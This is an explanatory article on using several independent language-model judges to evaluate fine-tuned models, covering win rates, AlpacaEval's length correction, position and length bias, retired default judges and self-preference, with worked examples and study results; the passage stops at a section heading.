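# Using Several Independent Judge Models to Evaluate Fine-Tuned Language Models

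## How a judge model turns answers into a win rate

Fine-tuning is extra training that changes how a language model answers. It is hard to check whether it worked, because most chatbot requests, such as explaining an idea or drafting an email, have no single right answer. Researchers therefore commonly use another language model as a judge. For each prompt, the judge is given one answer from the model being tested and one from a fixed comparison model, and it picks the better one. The tested model's win rate is the share of prompts for which the judge picks its answer.

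A win rate describes how one judge scores a model's answers. Another judge may score the same answers differently, and a judge related to the model or its training data may score them too generously. This is why some evaluations use several judges that had no part in the training. The benefit of adding judges depends on how a single judge works and what errors it makes.

The case for using judge models is that they are cheap and agree with people fairly well. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. The developers of AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, instead tested how often each judge could predict the majority view of several crowd workers. A GPT-4 judge was right 69.2% of the time, and a single crowd worker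 65.7%. A thousand verdicts cost $13.60 from GPT-4 and $300 from people.

### One prompt through AlpacaEval 2.0

AlpacaEval consists of 805 prompts, chosen to resemble what users typed into an early chatbot demo. Version 2.0, released in January 2024, compares a model's answers with baseline answers from GPT-4 Turbo (the November 2023 version, gpt-4-1106-preview). The baseline answers are stored in a file and never change. GPT-4 Turbo is also the default judge, the one prescribed for official scores.

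AlpacaEval's documentation uses the prompt "How did US states get their names?" as an example. The tested model, the older GPT-4, writes an answer. The software pairs it with the stored baseline answer, shuffles the two, and has the judge pick the better one. In this example, the judge chose the baseline answer, citing more detail, more examples and bold headings, so the tested model got no credit for this prompt.

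That explanation came from a variant of the judge that writes out its reasons. The standard 2.0 judge outputs a single token naming its choice, and the software records the probability the judge gave each option. A confident win might count as 0.95 and a narrow one as 0.55. The win rate is the average of these numbers over all prompts, times 100.

Simpler benchmarks count whole verdicts, with half a point for a tie. Ten invented prompts show the two methods side by side:

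| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on tested model | win | win | win | win | win | tie | loss | loss | loss | loss |
| Points | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge's probability | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The points add up to 5.5, a win rate of 55%. The probabilities add up to 5.0, a win rate of 50%, because this model wins narrowly and loses badly. A model that matches the baseline scores 50% with either method.

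Ten prompts are far too few. With whole verdicts, the standard error in this example is about 16 percentage points, and with 805 prompts it falls to about 1.8. The standard error covers only the chance variation in which prompts the benchmark contains. If the judge has a consistent bias, adding prompts makes the win rate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

### Why the order of the answers matters

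One such quirk is sensitivity to the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, so that the two answers were about equally good, and showed each pair to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favored whichever answer came first. This was a hard test because near-identical answers give a judge little besides their order on which to base a verdict.

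The order of the answers still affects newer judges, though some only very slightly. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) had judges compare every pair in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins differed from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B, which in effect favoured one position 69% of the time. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that when judges had to choose the better of two summaries, swapping the order changed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the set-up.

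Position bias has two standard remedies. An evaluator can call the judge twice, once in each order, and award a win only if the same answer wins both times. Zheng and colleagues did this and counted the rest as ties. Or the evaluator can randomize the order and call the judge once, as AlpacaEval does. This takes half as many calls, and over hundreds of prompts each model gets the favoured position about equally often.

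Neither remedy recovers the verdict that a judge without order bias would have given. If a judge chooses by position alone on 30% of prompts, and prefers the tested model seven times in ten on the rest, the first group splits evenly under both remedies. The win rate is then 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 70 = 64%, where a judge without the bias would have given 70%. Both remedies stop order bias from favouring either model, but the bias still moves every win rate towards 50%. Two judges with the same preferences but different amounts of order bias will therefore report different win rates.

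### The length-controlled win rate

Length is harder to balance because an evaluator can't swap it between answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed how much length mattered by scoring GPT-4 Turbo against its own ordinary answers. It won 22.9% of the time when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

Their correction is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Fitted to the judge's verdicts, it splits each one into a part due to the model, a part due to length and a part due to the prompt:

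$$P(\text{tested answer wins}) = \text{logistic}\Big(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\big(\tfrac{\Delta}{s}\big) + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here θ is the tested model's general strength relative to the baseline. Δ is the length of its answer minus the length of the baseline answer, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect for this model. The last term accounts for prompts on which the baseline is unusually strong or weak, where γₓ is specific to the prompt and ψ is how much γₓ matters for this model. The tanh function flattens out for large inputs, so doubling the length difference less than doubles its effect.

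To get the length-controlled win rate (LC), the software deletes the length term, recomputes the probability for every prompt and averages these probabilities. The result estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

Suppose θ is −0.2, φ is 0.8, and the prompt term is zero. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gets a length bonus of 0.8 × tanh(1) ≈ 0.61. The sum is 0.41, which the logistic function converts to a 60% chance of winning. At two standard deviations, the chance rises only to 64%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.2, which gives a 45% chance. So on this estimate, a model that appears to beat the baseline comfortably would lose to it at equal length.

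Dubois and colleagues estimate the γₓ values once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and then fit the other numbers for each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change old scores. With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores under the concise and detailed instructions ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%, a much narrower range than before. The rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Some models changed rank. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. A fine-tuned Mistral model, whose answers were over a quarter longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%.

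The correction assumes that answers should be compared at equal length, but a longer answer is sometimes longer because it contains more. The correction can also be gamed to some extent. Dubois and colleagues raised a score from 3.7% to 12.2% by cutting most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters and keeping the good ones, even with a safeguard against this in place. And because the regression is fitted to one judge's verdicts, that judge's other biases, such as favoring headings or a familiar style, still affect the score.

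### Arena-Hard and MT-Bench

Papers on fine-tuning often report two other benchmarks alongside AlpacaEval. One is Arena-Hard, which uses difficult prompts, many of them on programming and mathematics. According to LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, version 0.1 uses 500 real queries from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and an early GPT-4 as the opponent. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that version 2.0 has 500 hard prompts and a separate set of 250 creative-writing prompts. The opponent on the hard set is OpenAI's o3-mini.

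*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) describes how Arena-Hard v2.0 is scored. The judge sees each pair of answers in both orders and chooses one of five labels: a strong or slight preference for either answer, or a tie. A strong preference counts as three wins, a slight one as one win and a tie as half a win. The default judge is unclear, because the code uses GPT-4.1 while the documentation gives the official configuration as Gemini 2.5 with a statistical correction for length and formatting. Readers can therefore learn little from an Arena-Hard v2.0 score unless they know which judge was used.

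Yorke also ran GPT-4.1 repeatedly on the same 500 pairs of answers, with identical instructions and the randomness setting at zero. The overall score changed by about one point between runs, but an average of 21.2% of prompts changed outcome. These changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. When two judges disagree on individual prompts, some of that disagreement may therefore be the same kind of variation that appears between runs of a single judge.

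MT-Bench is older and smaller. It has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories, and each question has a follow-up. Zheng and colleagues designed it for comparing answers in pairs or grading them one at a time. Papers on fine-tuning usually report GPT-4's average grade out of ten, which involves no opponent and so gives no win rate. Zheng and colleagues expected these grades to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge changes, because the judge grades each answer without another to compare it with.

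### The default judge has retired

AlpacaEval's official judge, gpt-4-1106-preview, is no longer available through OpenAI's standard service for developers. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives its shutdown date as 26 March 2026. The same page also listed the model for shutdown on 23 October, and a user in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* pointed out that it had already gone in March. Both dates have now passed, and by November OpenAI had removed the model from its list of coming shutdowns. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated access to a model after its shutdown date, so a few customers may still be able to use it.

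The other default judges are going the same way:

| Benchmark | Default judge | Shutdown date on OpenAI's service |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) | 26 March 2026 |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | GPT-4 Turbo | 23 October 2026 for the last version |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | GPT-4.1 in the code, Gemini 2.5 in the documentation | 14 January 2027 for GPT-4.1 |
| MT-Bench | GPT-4 | 23 October 2026 |

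When a judge model is withdrawn, the baseline answers survive because they are only text, and so do the verdicts that AlpacaEval has published for the models on its leaderboard. But most researchers can no longer place a new model on the old scale. Suppose a paper in 2027 reports a 60% win rate under a replacement judge and compares it with an older model's published 55%. The five-point gap mixes a difference between models with a difference between judges, and readers can't separate the two from these numbers alone. Researchers can fix this by having the new judge score the older model's answers as well, which AlpacaEval's files make possible for many models. Choosing a judge with downloadable weights prevents the problem from recurring, because nobody can withdraw a file that the evaluator already has.

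### Preference fine-tuning and the three roles

Many of the models that researchers score this way were trained on similar verdicts. In preference fine-tuning, the model writes two answers to a prompt, and a person, a small model built for scoring, or a general language model with instructions much like a judge's chooses one. After thousands of these choices, a training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the chosen ones more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely.

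Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does this by widening the gap in probability between the chosen and the rejected answer, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference point. Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) does without the frozen copy. It uses the average log-probability per token, so that long answers don't lose out merely for having more tokens, and it demands that the chosen answer lead by a set margin. For a prompt x with chosen answer y_w and rejected answer y_l, training reduces the loss

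$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where π is the probability that the model assigns to an answer, |y| is the answer's length in tokens, σ is the logistic function, β is a scale and γ is the margin. With β = 10 and γ = 3, two equally probable answers give a loss of 3.05. If the chosen answer averages −0.5 per token and the rejected one −0.9, the loss is 0.31, and there is little left to correct.

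The formula includes only which answer the feedback source chose, not how good either answer was. If that source tends to choose answers with bullet points, the trained model will probably use more of them, and a judge with the same tendency will then reward them.

A language model can be the tested model, the feedback source or the judge, and one model may fill more than one of these roles. A model that chooses between its own answers during training is both the tested model and the feedback source, which is called self-feedback. If a different model chooses between the answers, this is cross-model feedback. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of feedback using several judges, and a later section covers that experiment.

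The same model can also provide training feedback and judge the result. If GPT-4o picks the training answers and then scores the finished model, it is a training judge, and a high win rate may show only that the model has learned GPT-4o's preferences. A held-out judge had no part in producing the tested model's training data or feedback. AlpacaEval 2.0 has another overlap, because GPT-4 Turbo writes the baseline answers and also judges them. If it favours its own writing (self-preference), that would lower every other model's win rate.

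### Judge-specific and shared bias

A judge-specific bias is an error that one judge makes and others do not. Order bias is a clear example because its size and direction vary so much between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports results for three judges comparing pairs of summaries. When the order of the summaries was swapped, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inconsistent in 908 comparisons. It chose the second summary shown both times in 794 of these, and the first both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was inconsistent in only 142 comparisons and had almost no overall preference for either position.

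A shared bias is an error that most judges make in the same direction. A familiar example is a preference for longer answers. In tests by AlpacaEval's developers on version 1.0, when two answers differed noticeably in length, GPT-4 chose the longer one 68% of the time, Claude 66% and Llama 3 70B 79%. The crowd workers did so 64% of the time, which the developers suspect reflects how they collected the ratings more than what people really want.

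Longer answers are often better, so those figures alone don't prove an error. Zheng and colleagues tested for one more directly by padding 23 answers with a reworded repeat of a list, which added no information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 8.7%. All three judges made the same kind of error, but at very different rates. Most real biases are probably also partly shared between judges and partly specific to each one.

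Judge j's win rate is roughly Q + C + E_j, where Q is the win rate that careful readers would give, C is the bias all the judges share, and E_j is the judge's own error. If Q is 50, C is 8, and the three judges' own errors are +6, −1 and 0, the judges report 64, 57 and 58. The first judge stands out because of its own error, but the other two are also too high, by seven and eight points, even though they nearly agree. Subtracting one judge's score from another's cancels both Q and C, so comparing the judges can't show how much of the 58 is quality and how much is shared bias. Separating the two requires evidence from outside the panel, such as careful human ratings or a test like the padded lists, where the experimenter already knows that the answer did not improve.

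## How far win rates move when the judge changes

Gemma-2-9B-it, a small chat model from Google, gives a sense of how much judges can differ. Yin and colleagues report its AlpacaEval 2.0 scores from five judges, before any further training:

| Judge | LC (%) | Raw WR (%) | Added by length correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (default) | 51.1 | 38.1 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2-72B | 56.5 | 39.3 | 17.2 |
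| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.5 | 42.7 | 15.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 61.3 | 42.6 | 18.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 64.2 | 45.2 | 19.0 |

By GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts, Gemma is about level with the baseline at equal length. By Llama-3.3-70B's verdicts, it wins almost two comparisons in three.

For this model, the raw win rates differ by only 7.1 points between judges. The length correction, which the software fits to each judge's verdicts separately, adds the other 6.0 points of the spread.

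### Shifts, gaps and order

A new judge can move all the scores up or down together, widen or narrow the gaps between models, and change the order of the models. One equation separates these effects. If model m scores S_m with the old judge, its score with the new judge is

$$S'_m = a + b\,S_m + e_m$$

Here a is a shift that applies to every model, b scales the gaps between models, and e_m is the remainder for model m. As long as b is positive, a and b can't change the order. Two models trade places only when the trailing model's e term exceeds the leader's by more than b times the original gap, so small leads are the easiest to reverse.

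A shift in win rates between judges can invalidate comparisons with a fixed number, such as the claim that a model beats the baseline because it scores over 50%. It also makes scores from different judges unsafe to compare, but it does not affect a comparison between two models scored by the same judge.

When a new judge changes the gaps between win rates, claims about the size of an improvement may not hold. A ten-point gain from training may shrink to five points, although the trained model still scores higher. A change in the models' order is the most serious for fine-tuning research, because most papers in that field aim to show that one method is better than another.

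### Seven fine-tuning methods, two judges

All three effects appear in a comparison that Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) report in *RainbowPO*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each of seven methods for one pass through the training data, then scored the resulting models with both GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3-70B. DPO and SimPO are the methods from the previous section, RainbowPO is the researchers' own combination of existing techniques, and the other four also train on preferences.

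| Method | LC, GPT-4 Turbo (%) | LC, Llama-3-70B (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RainbowPO | 48.1 | 61.4 | +13.3 |
| SimPO | 48.0 | 61.9 | +14.0 |
| DPO | 38.0 | 55.5 | +17.5 |
| KTO | 35.6 | 55.9 | +20.3 |
| IPO | 34.8 | 52.7 | +17.9 |
| CPO | 31.9 | 53.3 | +21.4 |
| ORPO | 22.9 | 48.4 | +25.5 |

When the judge changes from GPT-4 Turbo to Llama-3-70B, each method's new score is roughly 36 plus 0.53 times its old score, and no method is more than 1.8 points away from that line. A ten-point gap between two methods under GPT-4 Turbo therefore becomes a gap of about five points under Llama-3-70B.

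The leftover terms are small but still swap the order of three neighbouring pairs: RainbowPO and SimPO, DPO and KTO, and IPO and CPO. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the methods in each pair were at most 2.9 points apart. The rank correlation between the two orders is still 0.89, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The choice of judge therefore affects a decision between DPO and KTO, but not one between SimPO and ORPO.

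The scores may have shifted upward because Llama-3-70B, a larger relative of all seven models, favors their style, or because GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the baseline answers, favors its own. Either preference could raise or lower all seven scores together without changing the models' ranking. The narrower gaps could come partly from order bias, which makes good and bad models look more alike.

The raw win rates are less stable. CPO ranks fourth when GPT-4 Turbo is the judge, 7.6 points behind RainbowPO, and first when Llama-3-70B is the judge, though by only 0.2 points. Answer length probably explains much of this change. CPO's answers were on average 28% longer than RainbowPO's, and in the AlpacaEval developers' tests Llama-3-70B chose the longer answer more often than GPT-4 did. The length correction removes most of the disagreement between the judges here, whereas it increased their disagreement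 about the untrained Gemma.

After three passes through the data, RainbowPO led SimPO by about three points with either judge, which supports the paper's main claim. But SimPO's lead over DPO was 4.75 points with GPT-4 Turbo and only 0.77 with Llama-3-70B. A paper using only one of these judges would have reported either a solid advantage or a tie, depending on the judge.

### Small design choices are the most exposed

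Papers on fine-tuning also report ablations, which add or remove one component of a method to see whether it helps. The effects are often only a point or two, so changing the judge can easily flip their sign.

Zhao and colleagues added six components to DPO, one at a time. Two of them improved the length-controlled score when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, and all six did when Llama-3-70B was the judge. One component changes the reference model that DPO uses during training. Adding only this change lowered the score by 1.7 points with GPT-4 Turbo and raised it by 2.9 points with Llama-3-70B.

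The paper summarizes each component by averaging the changes over both judges and over raw and length-controlled scores. The average for this component is only +0.04 because scores rose with one judge and fell with the other. Zhao and colleagues kept the component because it helped more in combination with others. Even in the finished method, its effect depended on the judge. Removing it lowered the score by 1.1 points with GPT-4 Turbo and raised it by 0.7 points with Llama-3-70B.

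Many of these effects are close in size to the standard errors, which for GPT-4 Turbo are about 0.8 points on length-controlled scores and 1.5 on raw ones, so some of the sign changes may be noise. An ablation result that could be noise is a poor basis for a design choice, whichever judge produced it.

### Is the reversal larger than the error?

The seven methods above all started from the same model. Yin and colleagues also published a leaderboard of more varied models, scored by GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen2-72B. It includes commercial models, models trained on outside data, and models trained with the authors' own method, in which a model learns from prompts, answers and preferences it produced itself.

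| Model | LC, GPT-4 Turbo (%) | LC, Qwen2-72B (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, SimPO-trained | 72.4 | 74.5 | +2.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, self-trained | 69.2 | 76.0 | +6.8 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 51.8 | −5.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 55.0 | 49.0 | −6.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, SimPO-trained | 53.7 | 54.2 | +0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.4 | 56.8 | +4.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, untrained | 51.1 | 56.5 | +5.4 |
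| Llama-3-8B, self-trained | 33.3 | 42.3 | +9.0 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 27.2 | 33.3 | +6.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, Magpie-trained | 24.2 | 26.2 | +2.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, untrained | 22.9 | 29.4 | +6.5 |

("Untrained" here means without the extra fine-tuning. Magpie is a method that trains on synthetic prompts and answers.)

No single line fits the change in win rates between these two judges. Win rates rise for nine models and fall for two. Both models that fall are from OpenAI, as is the judge that scored them higher. The next section discusses why a judge might favour models from its own developer.

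Both judges put the two trained Gemmas far ahead, the same five models in the middle and the same four at the bottom. The order within the middle five changes a great deal, however. GPT-4o drops from first to fourth, and the untrained Gemma rises from last to second.

The top two models also trade places. GPT-4 Turbo puts the SimPO-trained Gemma 3.2 points ahead, and Qwen2-72B puts the self-trained one 1.5 points ahead. Before calling this a reversal, it helps to work out how large a gap chance could produce. The leaderboard gives a standard error of 1.4 points for each model with GPT-4 Turbo. For two independent scores, the error of the difference is

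$$\sqrt{1.4^2 + 1.4^2} \approx 2.0$$

and a common rule of thumb asks for a gap of at least twice that. The 3.2-point lead falls short. With Qwen2-72B the error of the difference is 2.3 points, and the 1.5-point lead is smaller than one standard error.

This calculation is probably too strict. Both models answered the same prompts, so some of the chance variation cancels, and length-controlled scores can have smaller errors than raw ones. If the errors were about 0.8 points, as in Zhao and colleagues' results, GPT-4 Turbo's preference for the SimPO-trained Gemma would pass the test, but Qwen2-72B's preference for the self-trained one still wouldn't. The safest reading is that SimPO has a modest lead under one judge and there is no clear difference under the other.

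GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are a better case. GPT-4o leads by 5.1 points when GPT-4 Turbo is the judge and trails by 5.0 when Qwen2-72B is. The errors of these differences are about 2.1 and 2.5 points, so both gaps just pass the test. The reversal appears only after the length correction. On raw win rates, GPT-4o leads by 10.7 points with GPT-4 Turbo and by 4.2 with Qwen2-72B.

The raw scores show a different reversal. The SimPO-trained Llama leads the self-trained one by 8.5 points when GPT-4 Turbo is the judge, but trails it by 3.2 when Qwen2-72B is. After length correction, it leads by 20.4 points with GPT-4 Turbo and 11.9 with Qwen2-72B. Changing the judge can therefore reverse a ranking on one metric but not the other, so a reader should check both before deciding that the judges disagree.

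Comparisons of each model before and after self-training are much steadier across judges. Gemma gains 18.1 points with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and 19.5 with Qwen2-72B, while Llama gains 10.4 and 12.9. These gains are several times larger than the errors, and too large for a moderate difference in the two judges' preferences to erase.

### A newer judge from the same developer

Replacing a judge with its successor can change the results as much as switching to another developer's model, as happened on Arena-Hard in 2024.

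Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Triple Preference Optimization*, replaced the default judge, GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4o, which was cheaper and which they considered more reliable. They then noticed a large discrepancy between their scores and the earlier published ones, and attributed it to the new judge. The models were published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had fine-tuned with different methods:

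| Method | Earlier score, GPT-4 Turbo (%) | New score, GPT-4o (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 36.6 | 40.1 | +3.5 |
| SimPO | 36.5 | 35.1 | −1.4 |
| DPO | 35.2 | 40.9 | +5.7 |
| CPO | 30.9 | 35.6 | +4.7 |
| SLiC-HF | 29.3 | 28.6 | −0.7 |
| ORPO | 28.2 | 34.8 | +6.6 |
| KTO | 27.3 | 34.7 | +7.4 |

SimPO went from 1.3 points ahead of DPO to 5.8 points behind it. The change of judge may not explain the whole shift, because Saeidi and colleagues reran the models themselves, and small differences in how they generated the answers could also have moved the scores.

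The best version of TPO, the paper's own method, scored 42.4% with GPT-4o as the judge, 1.5 points ahead of DPO. That lead is much smaller than the 5.7 points by which DPO's score moved when the judge changed.

Saeidi and colleagues checked their choice of judge by having both judges score the same answers from a TPO-trained model, then asking three researchers to assess the verdicts on 100 samples. The researchers' decisions were closer to GPT-4o's. This is a reason to trust GPT-4o more on individual prompts, but the sample contained only one model's answers, so it couldn't show which judge ranks the competing methods correctly.

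In this comparison, replacing the retired default judge raised KTO's win rate by 7.4 points and lowered SimPO's by 1.4, so researchers can't convert the old judge's scores by adding a fixed number of points.

### Agreeing on verdicts and agreeing on rankings

The percentage of verdicts on which two judges agree is weaker evidence about how models rank than it seems, although papers often report it to defend their choice of judge.

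*TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces TBPO, a method that applies preferences to each token instead of to whole answers, and tests it with two pairs of judges. In one test, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B compared six models' answers with the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies. The judges agreed on 90.0% of 1,180 comparisons.

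But both judges preferred the model's answer more than 90% of the time. Two judges choosing winners at random at those rates would agree on about 84% of comparisons. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.35, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Model | Win rate, DeepSeek-V3 (%) | Win rate, Llama 3 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TBPO-A | 96.0 | 98.0 |
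| TBPO-Q | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| TDPO | 90.5 | 90.3 |
| TIS-DPO | 88.0 | 92.3 |
| DPO | 87.5 | 86.2 |
| Starting model | 86.5 | 91.5 |

Both judges ranked the two TBPO versions first, the result the paper's argument depends on. The rest of the order is much less certain. DPO raised the starting model's win rate by one point under DeepSeek-V3 and lowered it by five under Llama 3 70B, but with about 200 prompts per model, neither difference is firmly established. The rank correlation between the judges is 0.71, and with only six models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 11% of the time.

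The other test used MT-Bench questions and compared TBPO-Q with three rival methods. This time the judges agreed on only 70.6% of 480 comparisons, yet they put the three rivals in exactly the same order. Three items fall into the same order by chance one time in six, so the perfect rank correlation of 1.0 is weak evidence. The win rates themselves are more reassuring, since the two judges differed by less than four points on each rival. (The paper is inconsistent about the second judge: the main text names Mixtral-8x22B and the appendix names Mistral-Large.)

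More agreement on verdicts therefore went with less agreement on the ranking. This can happen because disagreements change a ranking only when they help some models more than others. Two judges could disagree on 30% of prompts and still produce the same ranking if the disagreements help every model equally, while disagreement on 10% could move one model up several places if most of it helps that model. To show that its ranking is robust, a paper should therefore report each judge's scores for every model, as Nguyen and colleagues do, as well as the rate of agreement.

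### When a change of judge is likely to matter

The first thing to check is the size of the gap between two models. Among the seven methods trained from one Llama model, the new judge reversed no length-controlled lead larger than 2.9 points. On Yin and colleagues' more varied leaderboard, the largest reversed lead was 7.8 points, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet held over the April GPT-4 Turbo when Qwen2-72B was the judge. Leads in raw win rates are less reliable. GPT-4o's 12.3-point lead over the self-trained Llama became a 4.4-point deficit when the judge changed. These figures come from two pairs of judges, so they are a rough guide and don't guarantee that a larger lead will hold.

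A large gap is less reliable when the judge is related to one of the models being compared. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models offer useful help that the user hasn't asked for. In the hardest cases, the user had said the task was finished, and the model had to pick up a detail from earlier in the conversation and add something useful. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 graded the responses, and GPT-5.5, also from OpenAI, came first on these cases.

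To check for favouritism, Harfi and colleagues had two other judges regrade seven models on 50 of the dialogues. GPT-5.5 led the runner-up by 25.5 points with GPT-5.4, the original judge, by 8.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 and by 5.0 with Kimi-K2.6. It ranked first with all three, but most of its lead depended on the judge. A sample this size contains roughly 50 relevant cases, so five points amount to only two or three successful responses. The check was also incomplete because the new judges used grading criteria that GPT-5.4 had written.

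Judges agreed less on the order of all seven models on the whole test than on which model came first, with rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.89 between pairs of judges. The same was true in the fine-tuning studies, where a clear winner usually stayed first when the judge changed, but the order of the mid-ranked models shifted.

Subjective tasks give judges more room to differ. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, had judges from five model families score emotional-support conversations on qualities such as knowing when not to give advice. Individual judges agreed only moderately on the ranking, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.63. Scores on the ten-point scale varied about 15 times as much between judges as between two runs of the same judge. Estimating uncertainty by rerunning one judge would therefore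 have made the scores look much more certain than they were.

Some of this disagreement came from vague criteria. When Huang and colleagues rewrote the instructions to have judges count specific things in a response, the spread among strong judges fell by 85%. A much smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B, barely changed. Clearer instructions can make capable judges more interchangeable, although counting is harder to apply to AlpacaEval's broad question of which answer is better.

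The last two studies compared released models, not fine-tuning methods, so their figures may not carry over. Released models often differ widely in quality, which should make it easier for judges to agree on their order. But they also come from different developers, so a judge may be from the same family as one model and not the others. Fine-tuned versions of the same model are usually all equally related to the judge, but the gaps between them are often only a few points.

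## Why judges favour their own answers and answers like them

GPT-4 Turbo's higher scores for the two OpenAI models on Yin and colleagues' leaderboard look like favouritism, but they may also reflect merits in those answers that Qwen2-72B missed. The same doubt applies when a judge prefers its own answers. If a strong model rates its own answers above a weak model's 90% of the time, careful readers might well agree.

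Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. Family bias is the same tendency towards answers from models of the same developer or lineage. To measure either, researchers need an estimate of quality that doesn't come from the judge, and the size of the bias they find depends heavily on which estimate they use.

### Comparing a judge with other judges

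The cheapest approach is to have a group of models judge one another's answers, including their own. This gives a table with one row per judge and one column per model. A score in the table can be high because the model is good, because the judge is lenient, or because this judge favours this model. Subtracting the averages removes the first two:

$$r_{jm} = s_{jm} - \bar{s}_{j} - \bar{s}_{m} + \bar{s}$$

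Here s_jm is the score that judge j gives model m, s̄_j is the average of all scores from judge j, s̄_m is the average of all scores for model m, and s̄ is the average of the whole table (the grand mean). The grand mean is part of both averages, so subtracting them removes it twice, and the formula adds it back once. The remainder, r_jm, is the residual.

An invented example with three models:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Judge's mean |
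|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 75 | 56 | 46 | 59 |
| Judge B | 60 | 59 | 40 | 53 |
| Judge C | 54 | 44 | 43 | 47 |
| Model's mean | 63 | 53 | 43 | 53 |

Self-preference appears on the diagonal, where each model judges itself. The residual there is 6 for all three models: 75 − 59 − 63 + 53 for A, 59 − 53 − 53 + 53 for B, and 43 − 47 − 43 + 53 for C. Every other cell has a residual of −3.

Judge C favours its own model, even though it scores that model lowest of the three models. The 43 it gives equals model C's average across all judges, but judge C's scores are generally six points below the overall average.

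The residuals are somewhat too small. The table was built with a nine-point bonus in each judge's score for itself, but the method recovers only six points because the bonus also raises the averages that the formula subtracts. The error shrinks in larger tables, and with eleven judges the average residual is only one eleventh too small.

In *COMPOSITION, NOT CONVERSATION*, Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) had eleven open models that answer questions about images grade their own and each other's answers. For each of the 158,400 conversations, every model judged whether the final answer matched a reference answer. The strictest judge gave an average score of 40.4% and the most lenient gave 72.0%. The average scores the models received ranged from 33.4% to 62.9%, so the choice of judge affected scores about as much as the choice of model being graded.

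All eleven diagonal residuals were positive, with an average of 2.6 points. Much of that average comes from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest of the eleven models, which gained 12.9 points by grading itself. The other ten gained about 1.6 on average. Ministral-3-8B had the smallest residual, at 0.5 points. A judge with no self-preference would still show about 0.3 in a table like this one, because the other judges' bonuses affect the averages, so Ministral's self-preference is close to zero.

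Surprisingly, self-preference appeared even though the judges had a reference answer. AlpacaEval's judge has none, which leaves more room for taste. Family bias is hidden here because eight of the eleven models belong to the Qwen family. If Qwen judges favoured all Qwen models, most of that bonus would go into the judges' and models' averages, which the formula subtracts.

### Eight judges rank medical answers

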